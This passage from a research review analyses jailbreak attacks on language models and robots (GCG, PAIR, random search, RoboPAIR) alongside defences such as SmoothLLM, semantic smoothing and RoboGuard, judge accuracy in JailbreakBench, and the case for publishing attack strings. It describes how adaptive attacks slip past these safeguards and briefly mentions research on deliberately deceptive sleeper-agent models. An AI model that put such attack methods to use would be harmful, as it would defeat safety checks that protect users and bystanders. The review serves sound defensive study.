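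Neither paper explains the mismatch, but the set-ups differed in several ways. The SmoothLLM paper tested this attack on requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as judge, and plotted results from the best settings. JailbreakBench used its own requests, fixed settings and two judges. Llama Guard provided the votes inside the defence, and Llama-3-70B scored the final response.

The separate judges probably matter. In a test on 300 labelled exchanges, Chao and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 60.9% of jailbreaks. Suppose four of ten copies produce harmful responses. SmoothLLM always returns one of the six safe ones if its judge is perfect. But a judge that misses 61% of jailbreaks and raises no false alarms will mark some harmful responses as safe, and SmoothLLM will return one of them about 28% of the time. If the same judge also does the scoring, it will miss these failures, because it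 has already marked the returned responses as safe.

The judge cannot be the whole explanation, since the same judge was used for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. The readable template may account for much of the rest. A popular handwritten template with no suffix still worked on 73% of requests to Vicuna under SmoothLLM, slightly more than the random-search attack. SmoothLLM's random character changes can destroy a suffix while leaving a readable template mostly intact, so the attack's success depends on whether the model would refuse the template alone.

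### Attacks designed against the defence

All the JailbreakBench results come from transfer attacks, which are found on an undefended model and reused unchanged. Chao and colleagues point out that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. An adaptive attack, designed against the specific defence, is a better test.

Robey and colleagues tried to build an attack on SmoothLLM from GCG. GCG needs gradients, but SmoothLLM is not differentiable because it uses random sampling and a yes-or-no vote. They could not average the gradients over the altered copies either, because changing characters can change the number of tokens, which gives the gradients different dimensions. Instead, they ran GCG on a substitute for SmoothLLM that alters tokens rather than characters, then tested the resulting suffixes on the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG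 suffixes.

This is weak evidence of robustness. The stand-in alters only the suffix, while SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt, so the attack was optimized for a different defence. The paper's formal result that GCG cannot adaptively attack SmoothLLM is also narrow, because it follows from the lack of gradients, and PAIR and random search do not need gradients.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested SmoothLLM more directly by running PAIR against the defended model, so that the attacker model received the defence's responses. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 76% of 50 requests without a defence and on 48% with the swap version of SmoothLLM. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, fell from 90% to 56%. SmoothLLM kept some of its effect under direct attack, but about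 half of the requests still got through. The test was not fully independent, because Robey, Pappas, Hassani and Wong were among the paper's co-authors.

### The cost to ordinary users

SmoothLLM alters harmless prompts too, which lowers the model's accuracy. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches, using 20 copies at *q* = 5%. With swaps, which gave the attack success rates below 1% against GCG, it fell to 64.3%, about halfway to the 50% that guessing would give.

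Robey and colleagues describe performance on two other question sets, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, as particularly close to that of the undefended models. On OpenBookQA, however, Llama-2's score fell from 33.8% to 24.8% with the same swap settings, which is no better than chance on four-option questions. The ToxiGen results are weak evidence either way, because the undefended models scored only about 52% on a two-way classification.

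As a fix, the group proposed a tilted vote, which flags a prompt only if all the copies count as jailbreaks. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt. In their tests this restored performance on harmless instructions and blocked GCG about as well as before. But the rule as they describe it cannot block an attack that works on the original prompt, so the experiment must have used some other rule. If the prompt is not flagged, the user gets the jailbroken response to the original, and if it is flagged, the user gets a jailbroken response to one of the copies.

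### Semantic smoothing

Ji and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, kept the voting and replaced the typing errors with rewriting. A language model rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways:

- correcting the spelling
- changing the verb tense
- substituting synonyms
- translating
- summarizing
- paraphrasing
- reformatting

A small trained network chooses among them for each prompt. Training rewarded the network when the model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. After training, the network tended to choose summarising and reformatting for attacks, and light edits such as spelling correction for harmless prompts.

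Summarizing can help against PAIR because a summary may leave out the fictional frame that made the request seem acceptable. Earlier results in JailbreakBench also suggested that changing words might work better than changing characters. When Chao and colleagues gave each word a 5% chance of being replaced with a synonym, none of their reused attacks succeeded more than 24% of the time on any model.

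In a test of following precise instructions, Vicuna scored 46.8% undefended, 18.7% with SmoothLLM's swaps and 44.2% with semantic smoothing, a large gain for ordinary users. Semantic smoothing recovered only part of the loss on Llama-2, which scored 44.7% undefended, 14.3% with swaps and 31.1% with semantic smoothing.

On Vicuna, adaptive PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests against semantic smoothing and 48% against SmoothLLM, a difference of seven jailbreaks in 50 requests. Semantic smoothing's network had trained on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the same instruction-following test, which gave it some advantage. But AutoDAN, which was not in the training data, also succeeded less often against semantic smoothing (42%) than against SmoothLLM (56%). Semantic smoothing looks like a real improvement on SmoothLLM, but it is only a partial defence, since about a third of the PAIR attacks still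 succeeded.

The rewriting also suggested that GCG's gibberish works because at least some suffixes have a meaning to the model that people can't recognize. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the suffixes turned into familiar kinds of instruction, such as a request for a particular output format or for computer code. People shown two such paraphrases and one response correctly identified which prompt had produced the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

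### RoboGuard

Smoothing works only on the words of a prompt, but the danger of a robot's action depends on where the robot is. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore designed RoboGuard, a two-part defence that checks a robot's plan against its surroundings before the robot acts.

RoboGuard's first component is a language model that turns general safety rules into specific constraints. The designer gives it the rules, such as "do not harm others", and a list of the robot's functions. During operation, it also receives the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and the connections between them. It never receives the user's instructions, so a jailbreak aimed at the robot's planner does not reach it. For each rule, the model reasons about the map and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. If a person is standing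 in region 1, for example, it might write that the robot must never go there.

The second part is ordinary software that enforces the constraints. It converts them into a state machine, a diagram of permitted and forbidden situations, and steps through the proposed plan one action at a time. The robot carries out the plan if it ends in a permitted state; otherwise, the software falls back on the constraints alone. Ravichandran and colleagues say this part keeps as much of the user's plan as safety allows, but their published algorithm accepts or rejects the plan as a whole.

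Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second part always produces a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee has an advantage over SmoothLLM's because it needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is. But "safe" here means that the plan satisfies constraints written by a language model. If the model omits a danger, the software will enforce an incomplete list. The researchers acknowledge this and trace RoboGuard's failures to missing or unsuitable constraints. Some scenes, for instance, required the model to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

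### How well RoboGuard worked

The group tested RoboGuard on a Jackal, the wheeled robot from the RoboPAIR study, and used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints. They ran 210 trials of each attack, covering seven harmful actions, each worded ten ways, in three kinds of simulated environment.

| Input | Unsafe plans carried out, no guard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
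| Handwritten template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |

When the attacker could run RoboPAIR against the guarded robot, the rate was between 2.5% and 5.2%, depending on how much of the system the attacker could see. The SmoothLLM paper has no test this demanding, and RoboGuard's figures are far lower than any SmoothLLM achieved against PAIR on Vicuna. The comparison is loose because a robot with a short list of functions and an explicit map is much easier to constrain than a chatbot that can write anything.

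The model's written reasoning mattered a great deal. In the office-building environments, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time against the full system and 12.8% when the model wrote constraints without reasoning first. The rate rose to 25.7% when the model's output was also made more random. The theorem held in every version, so these differences come entirely from the quality of the constraints.

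On the physical robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. In one trial, the planner received an instruction to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away. Zero successes in 35 trials is encouraging, but even if the trials were fully independent, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 8%.

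RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks in these tests. Most of them, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A smaller test with rules for disaster response included a harder case, in which the robot had to approach people to assess their injuries, and RoboGuard allowed that too. The designers had left out the privacy rule for this setting because the robot's purpose was to find victims. A guarded robot's usefulness therefore depends partly on how well someone has chosen the rules for its job.

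RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, because it cannot protect a person whom the robot has not detected. Temporal logic over a list of places and actions is poorly suited to dangers that depend on speed or momentum. For these dangers, Ravichandran and colleagues suggest replacing it with another formal language, which the two-part design allows.

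## JailbreakBench, and how companies and other researchers used the work

Chao and colleagues created JailbreakBench to reduce conflicting results, such as those for SmoothLLM against random search. In the benchmark paper, they blame three faults in the field. Researchers had no standard practice for testing jailbreaks, and they calculated costs and success rates in ways that could not be compared. Many results also could not be reproduced, because researchers had withheld their prompts or code, or had attacked commercial models that kept changing.

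### What the benchmark supplied

The benchmark's dataset has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The group wrote 55 of them and took the rest from older collections, with 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. It checked that each request was distinct and that a text model could carry it out, since many existing collections contained duplicates and impossible tasks.

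Each harmful request has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its partner asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that reacts only to suspicious words will refuse both. Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%, so some of Llama-2's resistance to PAIR may have come from refusing to discuss the topics at all. The benchmark sets a very lenient limit, flagging a model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. Chao and colleagues call this part a simple sanity check and accept that developers might disagree about some borderline cases.

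The group also standardised the test conditions. It tested Vicuna, Llama-2 and date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, set the models to always choose the most likely next token, and cut off responses at 150 tokens. An online archive stores the prompts, responses, verdicts and query counts for each attack. A public leaderboard ranks attacks and defences. It uses code from RobustBench, a similar leaderboard that several of the European partners had helped build for image classifiers.

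Under the same test conditions, attacks on Llama-2 had very different success rates. PAIR succeeded on none of the 100 requests, GCG on 3%, and the random-search attack, developed by three of the European partners, on 90%. Testing with only PAIR and GCG would therefore have made Llama-2 look much more secure than it was.

JailbreakBench only partly solved the problem of comparing how many queries different attacks need. It reports an average of 34 queries for PAIR on Vicuna across all requests, including those where the attack failed, compared with 10 for the successful runs in the PAIR paper. Its figure for random search on Vicuna is 2, but this leaves out the queries used to find the attack's template and starting suffix. Comparing the benchmark's figures for the two attacks therefore sets all of PAIR's queries against only the last stage of random search.

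HarmBench, which another team released shortly before JailbreakBench, has a wider scope that includes copyright and models that accept images. It also supplies standard implementations of attacks. JailbreakBench standardizes how defences are tested but lets attackers write their own code, because an adaptive attack has to change with the defence. The first version of the JailbreakBench paper wrongly stated that HarmBench had not published its jailbreak strings. They had been online since February 2024, so JailbreakBench's archive was less unusual than that version suggested.

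### Choosing a judge

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts and responses. Three experts labelled them, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the group treated their majority vote as the correct answer. The group then added 100 harmless exchanges from XS-Test that look like harmful ones, and compared six judges on all 300 examples.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless exchanges marked as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
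|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Phrase list | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts on just one more example than GPT-4 did. The group chose Llama-3 because its weights are open, whereas GPT-4 is expensive to query and OpenAI can change it at any time.

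The phrase list would do better in an ordinary attack test than its 56% suggests. The error rates imply that 190 of the 300 examples were not jailbreaks, and that the list wrongly marked 122 of these as jailbreaks. It would misjudge nearly all of the 100 XS-Test examples, because a helpful answer to a harmless question contains no refusal phrase. If it misjudged all 100, it made 22 mistakes on the other 90, or 24%, which is close to the 23% false-alarm rate in the PAIR paper.

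On Chao and colleagues' own examples, Llama-3-70B flagged 126 jailbreaks where experts counted 110, because it raised 22 false alarms and missed only 6 jailbreaks. They nevertheless describe its fairly low false-alarm rate as a way of keeping the benchmark conservative.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on 400 human-labelled responses to PAIR, GCG and three other attacks. JailbreakBench's method had the lowest F1 score, 81.2%. (F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of real jailbreaks found.) HarmBench's classifier scored 88.5%, although it had ranked below JailbreakBench's method in the Penn study. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and grades how well the response answers each one, scored highest at 92.5%.

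The two studies don't directly contradict each other. HarmBench's classifier made many of its mistakes on the XS-Test examples, which Mu did not use. Mu also gave JailbreakBench's instructions to a newer Qwen model that had been altered so it wouldn't refuse to read harmful text. The result is evidence about the instructions, and Llama-3-70B might have followed them better or worse.

Mu's second set consisted of 330 responses in which GPT-4o mini had not refused but might not have given real help. Only 64.7% of the responses that the JailbreakBench method classified as jailbreaks were classified correctly. Mu's figures imply that the method counted about 85 jailbreaks, compared with 73 in the human labels, giving a success rate of 26% instead of 22%. The overall rate was more accurate than the individual classifications because false positives and misses partly cancelled out. The errors would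 still affect a researcher studying the successful prompts one by one.

### Two sets of scores for PAIR

The PAIR paper reported success on 88% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to GPT-3.5, with Llama Guard as judge. In JailbreakBench, with Llama-3-70B as judge, PAIR scored 69% on Vicuna and 71% on GPT-3.5. Both papers used the same requests, attacker model and search settings. Vicuna was much easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 in the PAIR paper's results, but the two-point gap in JailbreakBench is within the margin of error, which is about nine points either way for a rate near 70% on 100 requests.

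PAIR's score rose on GPT-3.5 and fell on Vicuna, whereas a stricter or more lenient judge would have moved both scores in the same direction. Llama Guard misses so many jailbreaks that it could easily have undercounted PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5. The fall on Vicuna may come from false alarms that ended PAIR's search before it found a real jailbreak. JailbreakBench doesn't allow attacks to use its scoring judge during the search, so that judge can count a request as a failure even when PAIR stopped because it appeared to have succeeded.

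These explanations fit the numbers, but nobody tested them by giving both judges the same saved responses. The target models' versions or settings may also have differed. Either way, a reader can't take 88% or 69% as PAIR's true success rate on Vicuna.

### Limits and age

JailbreakBench covers only text. It doesn't allow attackers to change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or write the beginning of the model's reply, although both are possible with some models. It also limits responses to 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so the judge can detect whether a response starts to comply but often not whether the complete answer would be useful. A model can avoid refusing and still provide little help, so StrongREJECT, another benchmark, grades how specific and convincing a response is.

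The four models are also old, dating from 2023 or early 2024. The database of Stanford's AIMS site now marks JailbreakBench as saturated, which usually means a benchmark no longer distinguishes between the systems it tests. Slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describe how a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks falls further behind with every new paper until someone turns the new attacks into code it can run. JailbreakBench accepts new attacks, but it depends on researchers to submit them.

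Newer evaluations of leading models often measure how much effort a jailbreak takes instead of how often it succeeds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model remained vulnerable, but that the time needed varied. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The success rate was 100% throughout, so it would not have shown this progress.

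In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for less than an estimated $14,000. PAIR's cost of three cents for a successful attack on Vicuna is not directly comparable, because that attack produced a single answer and most of the requests were much less dangerous.

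### The case for publishing attack strings

Many researchers had been reluctant to publish working jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues shared theirs with leading AI companies, then put them online and gave three reasons for publishing them.

They argued that attackers could already produce jailbreaks because the code for most attacks was public. This is convincing for PAIR, which anyone could run for a few cents, but less so for GCG, where a finished string saves the user nearly two hours on a data-centre processor, or for random search, which needed a handwritten template and a good starting suffix. In the industry-backed *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) suggest asking whether a release materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. By that standard, releasing the strings that jailbroke GPT-4 on 78% of requests was more serious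 than releasing the PAIR prompts for Vicuna. OpenAI could at least patch GPT-4, but nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The group also argued that search engines already provide most of this information, so publishing jailbreaks for 100 requests adds nothing new. Meta's tests of Llama 3, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), support this for models of that time. Small teams spent six hours planning fictitious biological or chemical attacks, some with the internet alone and others with Llama 3 as well. Llama 3 made no significant difference to the quality of their plans. But the argument gets weaker as models become better at helping someone through a difficult project. Users can also put other requests into a published template, so the limit of 100 requests offers only partial protection.

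Finally, Chao and colleagues expected developers to make models safer by training them on the archived strings. In the RoboPAIR paper, Robey and colleagues went further and wrote that chatbot defences critically rely on jailbreaks from public benchmarks and bug bounties. This is the strongest of the three reasons, but once a developer has trained a model on the archive, a good benchmark score against the same strings shows little about how the model would handle new ones.

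Maple and colleagues make this objection to open benchmarks in general, and add that developers can also optimize against a public judge. They therefore withhold their prompts, code and the names of their attacks. Their results give reason for this concern. Across eight open models, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. These models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a familiar jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues also consider other explanations, including robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts and mistakes by the judge.

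Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to decide between those explanations. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorized reviewers, and one of its member organizations has examined the attack code, but other researchers cannot download the responses and relabel them, as they can with JailbreakBench. A reasonable compromise would be to publish old attacks for training and checking, and hold back new ones for testing. JailbreakBench's decision to publish was easier to defend in 2024, when its targets were weaker models and researchers badly needed results that others could check, than it would be for a leading model today.

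### Use by companies and other researchers

Other researchers adopted JailbreakBench quickly. Two months after its release, Chao and colleagues listed two papers that had used its archived attacks, one that had used its judge's instructions and six that had used its requests. The six included a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues on how models represent refusal internally. Chao and colleagues also report that Google's Gemini team used the requests in its work on Gemini 1.5. At this early stage, people mostly used JailbreakBench as a list of harmful requests. Using the same requests isn't enough to make results comparable with the leaderboard, which also requires the same settings and judge.

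In the RoboPAIR paper, Robey and colleagues made a bigger claim for PAIR, writing that it is "widely used to stress test production LLMs", meaning language models in commercial use. They named Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models, and cited one document for each company.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, used "adversarial multi-turn automation similar to PAIR" for some techniques and risk categories. PAIR sends each prompt to the target model in a new conversation, so if "multi-turn" refers to the exchange with the target, Meta had changed an important part of the method. The red team found that longer conversations generally produced more harmful output, which would have been a good reason for the change. Meta doesn't report a success rate for the automated attacks or separate their contribution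 from that of its human testers. But it used the red team's findings to improve its safety benchmarks and training data, so a method resembling PAIR probably had some influence on how Meta made Llama 3 safer.

For Anthropic, Robey and colleagues cited *Sleeper Agents*, a research paper about models deliberately trained to deceive. An experiment on such models is not a routine safety test of a commercial product. Chao and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of training a model on jailbreak strings. For OpenAI, Robey and colleagues cited the system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied this reasoning model. Their three documents are weak evidence that PAIR was "widely used", since at least one describes a variant of PAIR and another describes a research experiment. They do show that PAIR had appeared in the companies' safety literature within about a year.

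PAIR's use in academic research is easier to establish. Both of the human-labelled sets in Mu's 2026 comparison of judges include responses to PAIR attacks, and one also takes some of its harmful questions from JailbreakBench. That set's target models are Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same four families that JailbreakBench started with. In September 2026, researchers were still using the group's attack and questions to check judges, but partly on responses from models that had long since stopped being representative.
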